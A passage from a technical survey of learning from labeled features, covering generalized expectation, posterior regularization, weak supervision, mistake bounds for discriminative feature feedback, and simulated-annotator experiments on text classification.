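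The saving requires some target probabilities to be exactly zero. Mann and McCallum had given 0.99 to a word's main label and divided the rest among the other labels. Druck, Settles and McCallum instead split the whole probability among the labels the person chose, so "included", which a user labeled as both *utilities* and *features*, got 0.5 for each. If a word has only one label, its target is 1 and the divergence keeps falling as the prediction approaches certainty, so only the prior and the other terms in the objective discourage overconfidence. In the experiments by Druck and colleagues, the change made no significant difference to final accuracy.

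Mann and McCallum also tried estimating the targets from examples. The word "address" usually introduces a street address, but in "please include the address of this rental" it belongs to the contact details. An annotator can label some occurrences in context, and the program uses the resulting proportions as the target. In a simulation with existing annotations, accuracy was 73.0% with proportions from all the available occurrences and 68.3% with the 0.99 rule. With just one labeled occurrence per word, accuracy was much lower than with the rule, because a single unusual occurrence could set the target. For the same number of labeled occurrences, covering more words helped more than measuring a few words precisely.

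Better targets did help here, which complicates the earlier conclusion about precision. Mann and McCallum also believe that people have good intuitions about such proportions, and suggest that "John" is a person's name perhaps 95% of the time and "Brown" perhaps 40%. But their experiment did not test those intuitions, because it used proportions calculated from counted labels.

### Local optima and repeated passes

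Training increases the objective until it can improve it no further. If the penalty it reduces is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, this always leads to the best solution. But Mann and McCallum point out in their 2010 article that the GE penalty is not convex, either for sequence models or for plain classifiers.

The penalty is not convex, as a small example shows. Suppose two messages contain "puck", and their other words let the model score them separately. Scores of 3 and 1.71 give hockey probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, which average to the target of 0.9. Swapping the scores works equally well. Halfway between these two solutions, both scores are about 2.36 and the average probability is 0.91, which misses the target. If the penalty were convex, any point halfway between two minima would also be a minimum.

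Because the GE objective is non-convex, the result can depend on the starting weights. For sequences, Druck, Settles and McCallum first used GE to train a logistic regression model that labels each word from the words around it, then used its weights to initialize the CRF. Mann and McCallum started with all weights at zero in their 2010 experiments and still got good results.

The average inside the divergence also adds computation. The gradient for any weight depends on q, which in turn depends on every unlabeled message that contains "puck", so the learner has to predict all of these messages again before each exact update. This makes it hard to learn from one message at a time. Training time still grows only in proportion to the amount of unlabeled data, which is better than many methods for unlabeled data achieve.

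### Related ways of using constraints

Several groups developed similar methods at about the same time. The methods differ mainly in what they constrain. *Posterior regularization* constrains a second set of predictions, which is then used to train the model. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) alternate between two steps. They find the predictions that satisfy the constraint and are closest to the model's own, then retrain the model using these predictions as temporary labels.

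Suppose two messages contain "puck", and the model gives them hockey probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The first step raises the average to 0.9 with the smallest possible change, as measured by KL divergence. It does this by multiplying the odds of hockey in both messages by the same factor, about 6.3, which raises the probabilities to 0.86 and 0.94. The second step trains the model as usual with these probabilities as soft labels, and the cycle repeats with the new model.

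Because one step deals with the constraint and the other with the weights, the program never has to compute a covariance between them. According to Ganchev and colleagues, existing GE programs for sequences were prohibitively slower with many constraints. However, the constraint holds exactly only for the temporary labels. The trained model may not satisfy it, although they report that a flexible enough model usually comes close. They used the method for tasks beyond text classification, such as matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation, where one constraint was that each word should have at most one counterpart on average.

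Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009), in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, arrived at the same objective while looking for an alternative to GE that needed less computation, and reported comparable accuracy. Their version can update the weights after each message and also accepts ranges. A person could say that 70% to 90% of the documents with "firewire" are about Macs, and any proportion in that range would carry no penalty. A range seems more natural than a single number for someone who knows that a word is a good clue but not exactly how good.

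*Constraint-driven learning* constrains each output separately. In *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) trained a program to find the author, title and other fields in academic citations. After training on 30 labeled examples, the program put the first words of one title, "Program analysis and", in the author field. A rule that fields can change only at punctuation marks corrected the mistake. Their algorithm scores possible labelings of each citation, subtracts a penalty for every broken rule, keeps the best 50, and retrains on them.

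This suits rules about the form of an answer, which hold for nearly every citation. It suits "puck" less well, because every baseball message with the word would break the rule, even if such messages were no more common than expected. The developer can express a tendency only by setting the size of the penalty. Chang and colleagues based it on a rough guess at how often the rules fail (1 time in 10,000 for citations and 1 in 10 for apartment ads) and adjusted it on separate data. They also needed some labeled examples to start, whereas GE can start from labeled features alone.

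Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families*, treat every kind of statement as a measurement of the unknown labels:

τ = Σ_i σ(x_i, y_i) + noise

The sum runs over all unlabeled instances, and σ (unrelated to the σ in the prior) defines what is counted. If σ counts hockey messages that contain "puck", and 1,000 messages contain the word, a person's statement might become τ = 900 with noise of up to ±50. If σ covers only one message, the measurement is an ordinary label. The method searches for weights that are probable given all the measurements, so it constrains the true labels and allows for errors in the statements.

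Liang and colleagues object that GE does not handle redundant information coherently. If "puck" and "NHL" occur in exactly the same messages, for example, labeling both adds two identical terms to the GE objective. This doubles the pressure on the weights, although the second label adds no information. With exact constraints on a set of temporary labels, the second constraint would change nothing, because any labels that satisfied the first would already satisfy it. On apartment ads with 100 labeled examples and 33 labeled words, their method reached 82.5% accuracy, against 80.5% for GE. With 10 labeled examples, GE did better, at 74.6% against 71.4%. These results fit their claim that the framework combines different kinds of information better as more of it arrives, but the two systems also used different features.

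The full measurement model requires too much computation to use directly, and Ganchev and colleagues show that the other methods approximate it. The full model measures how well every possible labeling fits the measurements, while GE measures only how well the average labeling fits. Posterior regularization replaces the model's predictions with temporary ones nearby, and constraint-driven learning narrows these down to one labeling or a few. Liang and colleagues themselves optimize the posterior regularization objective. For a person labeling words, the choice of method therefore affects training time and the form of the statement more than the kind of knowledge required.

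### From expectations to weak supervision

Singh, Yao and colleagues (2010), in *Constraint-Driven Rank-Based Learning*, tried to make such constraints practical for larger models, in which so many labels depend on one another that computing predictions before every update is very slow. They looked for a way to use constraints with SampleRank, an algorithm that updates the weights while it is still searching for the best labels. Roth (2020), in *Incidental Supervision*, moved further from explicit statements about features. One approach discussed there learns to represent the meaning of sentences by observing how the model behaves when it acts on them.

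By 2010, Mann and McCallum, as well as Ganchev and colleagues, were calling this kind of input weak labels or weak supervision. The term "weak supervision" later became closely associated with *labeling functions*, which the Stanford system Snorkel popularized. A labeling function is a short program that either votes for a class or abstains. One that returns "hockey" for every message containing "puck", and abstains otherwise, is a labeled feature written as code. Other functions can use patterns, databases or existing classifiers, so they can express more than a label on a single word.

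These systems turn statements about features into labels for documents, an approach Druck and colleagues had set aside. They had tested a simple version, letting labeled words vote on the class of each document and then training on the results, but GE did better on most datasets. Snorkel improves on simple voting by estimating each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree and disagree. This estimate replaces the fixed 0.9, but it can be wrong if several functions make the same mistakes. Two functions that look for "puck" and "NHL" may often agree only because they fire on the same messages, so redundant statements can cause problems here too.

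## What has been proved about feature feedback

Researchers have proved theorems about how much feature feedback can help and how accurate it has to be. The theorems cover two kinds of feedback: predictive features, such as "puck" for hockey, and discriminative features, which separate one instance from another. All of them rest on assumptions about the people giving the feedback, and some of these assumptions are much easier to meet than others.

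### Highlighted words and topics

Poulis and Dasgupta's *probabilistic disjunction model* attaches classes to topics instead of words. It assumes that a program has already described each document as a mixture of T topics. Each topic either points to one of k classes or is ambiguous. The topics that point to a class form the set P of predictive topics, and every document contains at least one of them. The model labels a document by picking one of its predictive topics at random, in proportion to their shares, and using that topic's class. If skating points to hockey and batting to baseball, a message that is 30% skating, 10% batting and 60% ambiguous chatter gets the label "hockey" with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

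The learner has to work out which class, if any, each topic indicates. Poulis and Dasgupta prove that with labels alone, even finding an assignment consistent with the observed labels is NP-hard. An efficient method for this problem would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known efficient method.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a collection of documents. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", holds. Each variable has two topics, one for "A" and one for "not A". A document split equally between them appears twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1, so one topic must point to 0 and the other to 1. For each clause, a document with label 1 is split equally among the clause's three topics, so at least one of them must point to 1. Any valid assignment of classes to topics therefore solves the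 puzzle.

This is a worst case, and real collections may be much easier. The result also concerns computing time, so it doesn't show that a learner with unlimited time would need many labels.

Highlights make the problem tractable because they indicate topics directly. When an annotator labels a document and highlights some words, the program selects the topics that those words probably came from. In one newsgroup message, for "bike" and "biker", it selects a topic whose other common words include "ride" and "helmet". The program counts how often it selects each topic in documents of each class. Once it has selected a topic n₀ times, with at least a fraction λ of those selections in one class, it assigns the topic to that class.

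The guarantee needs two assumptions about the annotator:

- Highlights are not systematically misleading. When the program selects a predictive topic, the document has that topic's class with probability at least 2λ. Any class that a topic does not point to has a probability of at most λ/2.
- Annotators don't systematically avoid an informative topic. The chance of selecting it is at least a fixed multiple of its share among the document's topics for that class.

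Then n₀ = (6/λ) ln(Tk/δ) selections per topic are enough to get every such topic right with probability 1 − δ. (The theorem as printed has ln(Tk)/δ, but the proof needs ln(Tk/δ).) If the predictive topics are all equally common, the number of documents the annotator has to label grows as |P| ln(Tk). Irrelevant topics add little to this number. With 20 classes, going from 200 topics to 2,000 raises ln(Tk) from 8.3 to 10.6.

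The constants are less encouraging. With 200 topics, 20 classes, 95% confidence and λ = 1/10 (the value in Poulis and Dasgupta's experiments), the formula gives 677 selections per topic, while the experiments used two. The theorem is therefore more useful for estimating how the work grows than for estimating how many documents a project needs.

The assumption about misleading highlights is also stricter than it looks, because it allows an ambiguous topic only when there are at least four classes. No class may have a share above λ/2 in such a topic, and λ is at most 1/2 because 2λ is a probability. Each share is therefore at most 1/4, and the shares must add up to 1. In a task with just baseball and hockey, the guarantee holds only if highlights never lead to an ambiguous topic. People do seem to pick informative words. In four of five newsgroups in a small study, the words that five annotators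 chose were better predictors on average than the words they passed over.

### A smaller error bound for linear classifiers

Poulis and Dasgupta also analyze the reduced penalty on relevant words in a linear classifier. They start from a general bound. With probability 1 − δ, every classifier in a set F satisfies

expected loss on new documents ≤ average loss on n labeled documents + 2R_n(F) + M √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

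M is the largest possible loss. R_n(F) is the *Rademacher complexity* of the set, which measures how well its classifiers can fit labels chosen by coin flips. If they can fit almost any labels, a good fit to the real ones is weak evidence of learning.

The theorem assumes that some good classifier w* uses only a few features, and that the annotator has identified all of them. Dividing the penalty on those features by c then gives

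R_n(F) ≤ ‖w*‖ × max √( ‖x_R‖² + ‖x_o‖² / c ) × √(2/n)

Here x_R holds the relevant features of a document, x_o holds the others, and ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length. The maximum is over all documents. Without feedback, c is 1.

The gain depends on how much of each document is irrelevant. Suppose every document has length 1 and the relevant words make up 10% of its squared length. With c = 20, the bound on R_n falls to √(0.1 + 0.9/20) ≈ 0.38 of its former value. Without feedback, the same reduction would take about seven times as many labeled documents. If the relevant words make up 90%, the bound falls only to 0.95 of its former value. Most words in a typical message have little to do with its class, so text is a favorable case. But because the bound uses the maximum over documents, a single document of length 1 made up entirely of relevant words would cancel the gain. Since this is an upper limit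 on the error, the error itself may fall by less.

The bound depends a good deal on whether the annotator finds every relevant feature. If the annotator misses words that carry a tenth of the squared weight in w*, and the marked words still make up 10% of each document's squared length, the same proof gives 0.65 instead of 0.38. With c = 1,000, the bound would be about three times as large as with no feedback, because the penalty on the missed words would be far too severe. This is a good reason to trust annotators only moderately, even if every word they mark is relevant.

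A stricter approach is to rule out every classifier that disagrees with the feedback. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) analyzed this approach for linear models and two-layer neural networks, with feedback about how the prediction should change as each feature changes. For a linear model with 1,000 features and instances spread evenly over a sphere, the bound on R_n falls by a factor of ten if the feedback fixes the direction of the weights to within about 6 degrees. This is a demanding condition, since anyone who knew the direction that precisely would nearly have the classifier already.

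The error bound for learning with feedback as constraints compares the learner with the best classifier that satisfies those constraints. If the feedback is wrong, that classifier may be worse than the best one overall, and more labels will not close the gap. If the feedback only reduces a penalty, enough labeled documents can outweigh the mistake. *Few-Shot Learning with Per-Sample Rich Supervision* (2019) proves that information about which features matter in each example can reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

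### The seahorse and the horse

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) defines a precise protocol for feedback on discriminative features. In each round, the learner predicts the class of a new instance and shows an earlier instance of that class that it treats as similar. If the prediction is wrong, the person, whom these papers call the teacher, gives the correct class and a feature that separates the two instances.

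In their example, the learner predicts a seahorse is a mammal because it is similar to a horse. The teacher answers that it is a fish and that it lives in water. Whales live in water too, so the feature doesn't separate all fish from all mammals.

However, the feature must separate more than these two animals. The theory assumes that the instances fall into m groups unknown to the learner, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. All members of a group have the same class, though one class can include several groups. For any two groups with different classes, some single feature is true of every member of one and false of every member of the other. When the teacher corrects the learner, the teacher must give a feature that separates the two instances' groups in this way.

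Any set of classes that a decision tree can describe meets these conditions. A decision tree sorts instances by yes/no questions, and each endpoint of the tree can serve as a group. The separating feature for any two endpoints is the question where their paths split. More generally, the conditions allow classes defined by certain "or" combinations of "and" rules. Formulas of this general kind are computationally intractable to learn from labels alone in standard settings, but the algorithm here is simple and fast.

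The learner keeps a list of rules, each with a class, a stored instance and one or more conditions. It also keeps the first labeled instance as a default for anything that matches no rule. Dasgupta and colleagues ran the algorithm on a standard data set of 101 animals, with 21 yes/no features and seven classes. The first animal was a frog, so the default class was amphibian. The learner predicted that a herring was an amphibian and was told that it is a fish and has no legs. It created the rule "no legs → fish" and stored the herring with it. It then classified a sea snake as a fish and was told that it is a reptile and, unlike the herring, has no fins. The learner added the opposite condition to the herring's rule, which became "no legs and has fins → fish".

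### Counting the mistakes

A mistake by the default creates a rule with one condition, and a mistake by a rule adds one condition to that rule. The number of mistakes therefore equals the total number of conditions in the list, and the assumptions limit that number in two ways.

The learner creates at most m rules. The teacher's features separate whole groups, so every condition in the herring's rule holds for the herring's whole group. Later members of that group therefore always match the rule and never reach the default, so the learner never creates another rule for them.

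Each rule starts with one condition and gains another only when it misclassifies an instance from a different group. The new condition is false for that entire group, so no instance from the group can match the rule again. There are only m − 1 other groups, so a rule can have at most m conditions. There are at most m rules, so the learner makes at most m² mistakes.

The argument does not depend on the number of available features, so that number can be infinite. If the teacher uses only r different features, no rule can have more than r conditions, and the limit becomes rm.

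Dasgupta and colleagues also show that their algorithm can make at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes. With ten groups, its worst case is therefore between 36 and 100. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proved that every algorithm's worst case grows at least in proportion to m². In their construction, each pair of groups has two features that might separate it, and the learner can find out which one does only by making a mistake on that pair. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the learner can't use answers about one pair to work out another.

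In the animal experiment, the learner made 14 mistakes before it settled on a final list of eight rules plus the default. A list of that length implies at least nine groups and a limit of at least 81 mistakes, so the guarantee was quite loose here. A program, rather than a person, chose each feature at random from those that differed between the two animals, and Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that a human teacher might choose more sensibly. They report a single run, with no comparison to learning from labels alone and no test on animals held back from training.

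The final rules are also hard to read on their own. One of them classifies any animal that isn't aquatic as an insect, which works only because earlier rules have classified the other land animals. Finding a shorter list with the same guarantee was an open problem.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

The proof can fail if the teacher gives even one wrong answer. For example, if the teacher gives a feature that is true of some herring-like fish, the learner adds the opposite condition to the herring's rule, and those fish no longer match it. Dasgupta and Sabato therefore allow up to k *exceptions*, instances whose class or feature doesn't fit the m groups. An exception may be an error by the teacher or an awkward case such as the platypus.

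In principle, the original algorithm can already handle exceptions if each one becomes a group of its own. But the other groups may have to split up, because a single feature must still separate each of them from the exception. Dasgupta and Sabato give an example with d yes/no features in which every instance has the same class, except the one where every feature is "no". Two instances that each have a single "yes", for different features, cannot share a group, because no one feature separates both from the exception. The exception therefore raises the number of groups needed from one to at least d + 1. For the 33,378 word features in the Reuters earnings task, the m² limit on mistakes would rise from one to more than a billion.

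Their own algorithm, RobustDFF, is slower to believe the teacher. It adds a condition to a rule only after the teacher has given the same feature more than s times, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could involve that feature for one rule. It also deletes rules that become too long or attract too many different objections. It makes at most

(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes, again regardless of the number of features. With ten groups and 100 exceptions, this is 13,200 if s is 1, and 111,210 if all the exceptions could involve the same feature.

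Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that the waiting is unnecessary. The improved algorithm adds every condition at once, as the original one does, but deletes a rule when it reaches m conditions. A sound rule never needs that many because there are only m − 1 other groups to exclude. An exception must therefore have created or corrupted any rule that long. Each exception can spoil at most one rule, which limits the learner to m + k rules with about m mistakes each. Sabato's bound is m(m − 1) + mk, which is linear in k instead of quadratic and equals 1,090 in the same example.

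(The proof seems to leave out the mistakes that create rules. With one group and one exception, the bound allows one mistake, but the algorithm can make two. It misclassifies the exception and creates a rule that has no conditions yet, and that rule misclassifies the next ordinary instance. Counting these mistakes adds at most m + k, so the bound is still linear in k.)

Each exception can still cause about m mistakes. Sabato reduces this to about six, on average, if every group has its own class. In that case, when an instance of a known class doesn't match that class's rule, the learner can identify which rule to repair and remove one condition from it instead of starting a new rule. This restriction is severe, since even in the small animal data set the reptiles formed at least two groups.

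Mistakes caused by exceptions are easier to limit when instances arrive at random instead of in the worst possible order. Suppose a fraction ε of the instances are exceptions. Dasgupta and Sabato's bound on the long-run mistake rate can be as high as about m² times ε. Sabato shows that a learner can bring the rate as close to ε as desired. It first collects the features that the teacher gives most often, then searches for the best list of rules that uses only those features, although this search is not efficient. The number of instances the learner needs to come within α of ε grows roughly as m⁴/α³. With ten groups (m = 10) and α = 0.1, that is about ten million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

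### Other kinds of teacher

The limit of m² depends on the assumption about groups, which Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) drop in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*. They define a teacher as any pair of functions, where one gives the class of each instance and the other gives a feature for any two instances with different classes. The feature must be true of the new instance and false of the earlier one. The learner knows a set of possible teachers, called a *teacher class*, and one of them gives the answers.

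The dimension of a teacher class is defined using trees of possible conversations. Each node presents an instance and has a branch for every response the learner could give. A response includes an earlier instance as well as the predicted label, because a different comparison may lead the teacher to name a different feature. Every prediction in the tree is wrong, and for each path down the tree, at least one teacher in the class could have given all the answers. The dimension is the height of the tallest such tree.

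Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this dimension equals the lowest worst-case number of mistakes a deterministic learner can achieve. An adversary can force that many mistakes by following the tree. The learner can avoid making more by always choosing the response that minimizes the worst-case dimension of the remaining teachers, since each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one. For a looser version of the group model, in which R groups each have at most M defining features and everything else has a default class, the dimension is at most RM.

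The corresponding quantity for learning from labels alone is the *Littlestone dimension*, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose each instance is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and its class is the digit at one unknown position. The learner starts with two labeled instances, all zeros with class 0 and all ones with class 1. It can predict 0 every time and give the all-zeros sequence as its reason. At the first mistake, the teacher names the position that determines the class, where the new sequence differs from the all-zeros one. The learner then makes no more mistakes, so the dimension with feature feedback is 1.

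When the learner receives only labels, an adversary can always present a sequence with infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones among the remaining candidate positions. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary can call it wrong and still have infinitely many candidates left. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite.

This is a clear separation, but it depends on having infinitely many features and a teacher who names the one feature that determines the class. If one of 33,378 words determined the class, a learner with only labels could eliminate at least half the remaining candidates with each mistake, so it would make at most 15 mistakes.

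If the teacher departs from the chosen function in up to k rounds, the learner can restart the optimal algorithm each time it makes d + 1 mistakes, where d is the dimension. A consistent teacher can cause at most d mistakes, so the teacher must have deviated at least once in each run that ends in a restart. The learner therefore makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes in total. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can do much better for some teacher classes, where the worst case is at least (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes.

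The proof uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. For example, the secret could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Finding it takes two other points on the line, and one alone gives no information about it. With more complicated curves, it takes d points. In the construction, the learner gets one point from each feature the teacher provides, and it needs d points from comparisons with the same earlier instance to work out the correct classes. In a deviating round, the adversary gives an instance the wrong class. If the learner later uses that instance for comparison, the points it collects are useless, but it cannot tell until it has made d mistakes. The adversary can do this again with each deviation.

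This rules out a general *no-regret* algorithm, one whose mistakes beyond the number of deviations become a negligible share of all rounds over time. Such algorithms exist for learning from labels alone whenever the Littlestone dimension is finite. With feature feedback and d = 3, a teacher who deviates in about one round in twelve can make the learner's mistakes exceed the deviations by at least one-twelfth of all rounds, no matter how long the process continues.

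No real person would give features like those in the proof, and some teacher classes do allow no-regret learning. In the original group model, the dimension is proportional to m², yet Sabato's algorithm makes only about m mistakes per exception. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open why errors harm learning so much more with some teachers than with others. Randomization may be part of the answer in some settings. Iverson, Lechner and Sabato (2026) report in *On the Importance of Randomization in Discriminative Feature Feedback* that the gap between the optimal mistake bounds with and without randomization can be unbounded, unlike in learning from labels alone.

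### Do people give the features the theory needs?

In the group model, m depends on the teacher as well as the subject. A teacher could separate the seahorse from the horse by noting that it swims upright, which is true of few other fish. This answer doesn't count as an error, but it puts the seahorse in a smaller group, which increases m. If every feature fitted only one animal, the 101 animals would form 101 groups, and the limit would be 10,201 mistakes, which is too high to be useful.

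There is some evidence that people prefer broader features. Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, showed crowd workers three items at a time and asked for a feature that two of them shared and the third lacked. With random sets of sign-language clips, 60% of the answers distinguished one-handed signs from two-handed ones. Comparing items seems to help people find features that distinguish them. When ten workers tagged ten clips one at a time, they produced 33 tags, mostly about the signer's hair and clothes, all of which applied to every clip.

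Zou and colleagues also tried comparing two items at a time, which is closer to the discriminative protocol. Each collection had 100 items, and the program skipped any pair that a known feature separated. It soon ran out of pairs, after finding an average of 10.5 to 14.5 distinct and reasonably common features per collection. With three items at a time, it found 19 to 25. So a small number of features can separate most individual items. But the items had no classes, so the study couldn't test whether a feature held for every member of a group, as the m² proof requires.

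It is difficult to choose how broad a feature should be. Asked about a goat, a kangaroo and a car, one person may say that two are animals and another that two are mammals. In the algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues, a broad feature can prevent mistakes by excluding several groups from a rule at once, but it is also more likely to have exceptions, as "flies" does for birds. The tendency to repeat obvious features, which slowed Zou and colleagues down, may help here, because the limit of rm mistakes falls when the teacher uses fewer features. The analysis of RobustDFF assumes that the teacher always gives the same feature for the same two groups, but different people may notice different things.

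One way to get broad features is to ask experts how two whole classes differ. *ALICE* (2020) describes a system that does this, choosing the classes whose training examples are most similar in the model's representation. The question is as broad as the theory requires, but it can be harder to answer with one feature. For example, "lives in water" separates seahorses from horses but does not separate all fish from all mammals.

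In the theory, one feature is always enough, because a combination such as "lives in water and has gills" counts as a single feature. The mistake limit doesn't change, since it doesn't depend on the number of features. In practice, the teacher has to think of the combination, and the program has to check it for every new instance. People can name more than one difference. For *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games* (2017), annotators described several visual differences between two airplanes, such as "propeller on the nose" and "door near the wing". Any of these might separate the two airplanes, but perhaps only one would separate their groups, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

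The assumption is hardest to meet for words. If "puck" occurs in 30% of hockey messages, it can define a group only for those messages, and a single baseball message that mentions a puck is an exception. The other 70% need groups defined by other words, and many short messages may share no useful word, so the number of groups could approach the number of messages. Attributes such as "has fins" suit the group model much better because they usually hold for a whole kind of animal. For text, the topic model of Poulis and Dasgupta is more realistic because it allows words to be missing from most documents and highlights to be sometimes wrong.

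## Experiments with simulated annotators

The theorems describe how the work grows with the number of topics or groups, while experiments measure how much accuracy a few labeled words add on a real collection of text. Most of these experiments use a feature oracle, which can answer thousands of questions overnight, so researchers can repeat them on many random samples and check whether a difference is due to chance. The results also set a rough upper limit on the gain from human annotators, since a method that gains little from an oracle is unlikely to gain more from people.

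The limit is only rough because, as Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge, another way of picking words might do somewhat better than their ranking by information gain. Their oracle also has unrealistic advantages over a human annotator. The labels it uses presumably include those of the test documents, and it takes no time to answer. Researchers therefore have to assume how long a person takes to judge a word compared with a document, and most assume that a person can judge five words in the time it takes to judge one document.

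### Seven documents and a good list of words

Raghavan and colleagues ran their oracle on 42 tasks. Forty involved separating one category from the rest of its collection: 10 Reuters topics, 20 newsgroups, and 10 news events from TDT3, a collection that includes error-prone speech transcripts and machine translations. The other two tasks were to separate baseball from hockey and cars from motorcycles.

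The oracle kept only the most informative words and phrases. The learner then chose documents by uncertainty sampling. The researchers tried vocabularies from 32 features up to the full set, roughly doubling the size each time, and reported the best score for each task. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Collection | 7 documents, all features | 7 documents, oracle's features | 22 documents, all features | 22 documents, oracle's features | 1,000 random documents, all features |
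|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 20 newsgroups | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TDT3 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

(A second table in the same article gives 0.09 and 0.21 for TDT3 after seven documents. The scores are lower, but the gain is about the same.)

The gains are large for so few documents, although an F1 of 0.22 is still too low for most uses. The reporting method also favors the oracle. Because the full vocabulary was one of the options, the best score could not be lower than the score without feedback. Picking the best of about eleven sizes also turns some random variation into apparent gain. Averaging each score over ten runs reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

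The best vocabulary size grew with the number of labeled documents. For the newsgroups, it averaged 48 features after seven documents and 487 after 22, and with 1,000 documents the full vocabulary did best. A small vocabulary keeps the learner from relying on coincidences when it has little evidence, but later it leaves out useful words.

To summarize the whole learning curve in one number, the researchers defined *efficiency*:

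E = 1 − Σ [ F1₁₀₀₀ − F1_t(active) ] / Σ [ F1₁₀₀₀ − F1_t(random) ]

F1₁₀₀₀ is the score after 1,000 randomly chosen documents and is treated as the ceiling. The sums run over t = 2, 7, 12, ..., 42 labeled documents. If random choice leaves the classifier 0.30 below the ceiling on average and active learning leaves it 0.12 below, efficiency is 1 − 0.12/0.30 = 0.6. A value of 0 means active learning is no faster than random choice. Values above 1 are possible because 42 well-chosen documents sometimes beat 1,000 random ones.

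With the oracle's features, efficiency rose from 0.59 to 0.68 on Reuters, from 0.40 to 0.66 on the newsgroups and from 0.26 to 0.34 on TDT3. These figures are harder to interpret than the F1 scores because the researchers appear to have computed the random curve with the reduced vocabulary too. If so, efficiency mainly measures the benefit of choosing documents well once the vocabulary is fixed.

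A smaller vocabulary could help by producing better weights or by leading the learner to ask about better documents. To separate these effects, Raghavan and colleagues ran a version in which the learner chose its documents using all the features, and the oracle deleted features only at the end. The results were almost the same as when the oracle deleted features from the start, which was slightly but not significantly better after 22 documents. Most of the gain therefore came from a better model rather than better-chosen documents. The result after seven documents is weak evidence on this point, since the first two were random and the learner had chosen only five. Still, the experiment suggests that feature feedback could improve a classifier even after someone has finished labeling the documents.

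### How many documents a labeled word replaces

GE can train on labeled words without any labeled documents, which allows a more direct comparison. For each of nine tasks, Druck and colleagues trained one classifier this way and another on labeled documents with entropy regularization, which also uses unlabeled documents and favors confident predictions on them. They then looked for the number of labeled documents at which the two classifiers' scores were no longer significantly different.

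For baseball and hockey, the oracle labeled 50 words and GE reached an F1 of 0.954. The second classifier needed 200 labeled documents to match it. If labeling a document takes as long as labeling five words, the estimated speed-up is 5 × 200/50, or a factor of 20. Across the nine tasks, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 20.

These estimates assume that someone already knows which words to ask about, because the oracle used the true labels to pick the 25 most informative words for each class. In a second experiment, the candidates came from a topic model, which needs no labels. The oracle still supplied the answers, but it discarded any word that wasn't informative enough. Of the 50 candidates for baseball and hockey, it labeled only about 11. F1 fell to 0.915. Labeling only 40 documents was enough to match that score, so the speed-up was 4. Across all nine tasks, the speed-up ranged from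 1 to 5. It was lowest on WebKB, a collection of university web pages, where labeling words saved no time.

Much of the advantage in the first experiment thus came from knowing which questions to ask. The second set of estimates is more realistic, though perhaps a little low, because it counts a discarded word the same as a labeled one. Both sets also depend on the factor of five. With the factor of 3.7 that Druck and colleagues measured in their user study, the range of 1 to 5 becomes 0.7 to 3.7.

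The choice of words also affected how much GE improved on a simpler method, in which each labeled word votes for its class. With the oracle's 50 words, voting scored 0.925 on baseball and hockey, close to GE's 0.954. With the 11 words from the topic model, voting scored 0.779 and GE 0.915. When few words have labels, many messages contain none of them, so GE's ability to learn weights for unlabeled words matters more. On web pages about finance and healthcare, however, GE did worse than voting with the oracle's words, scoring 0.583 against 0.653.

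Druck and colleagues also tested a list of 138 words for the 20 newsgroups that Schapire and colleagues had published with their boosting method. Using the list alone, GE had an error rate of about 49%, compared with 64% for boosting. To match GE, boosting needed between 400 and 800 labeled documents in addition to the list, even though it could use phrases and GE used only single words.

### Choosing which feature to ask about

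A real system has to find good questions without seeing the labels. Druck, Settles and McCallum approached this as active learning with features in place of documents. In principle, the best question is the one whose answer is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty the most. This is the *expected information gain* of asking about feature k:

EIG(k) = Σ_g P(g) × average over x of [ H(p(y | x)) − H(p_g(y | x)) ]

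Here g is a possible answer, P(g) is its probability, and p_g is the model after retraining with that answer. H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. (Expected information gain differs from the information gain that oracles use, which requires the true labels.)

Retraining makes choosing a question slow. The apartment task has 11 possible labels, and the learner considers 500 candidate features at a time. Even if every answer names just one label, scoring all the candidates takes 5,500 rounds of training. At four minutes per round, the average for this task in the user study, choosing a single question would take about 15 days.

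They replaced it with a cheaper measure, based on the assumption that an answer removes all the uncertainty wherever the feature occurs. *Total uncertainty* adds up the entropy of the model's predictions at those places:

TU(k) = Σ H(p(y | x)) over all occurrences of k

This strongly favors common features. Dividing by the number of occurrences, C_k, would favor very rare ones instead. *Weighted uncertainty* is a compromise that multiplies the average by the logarithm of the count:

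WU(k) = log(C_k) × TU(k) / C_k

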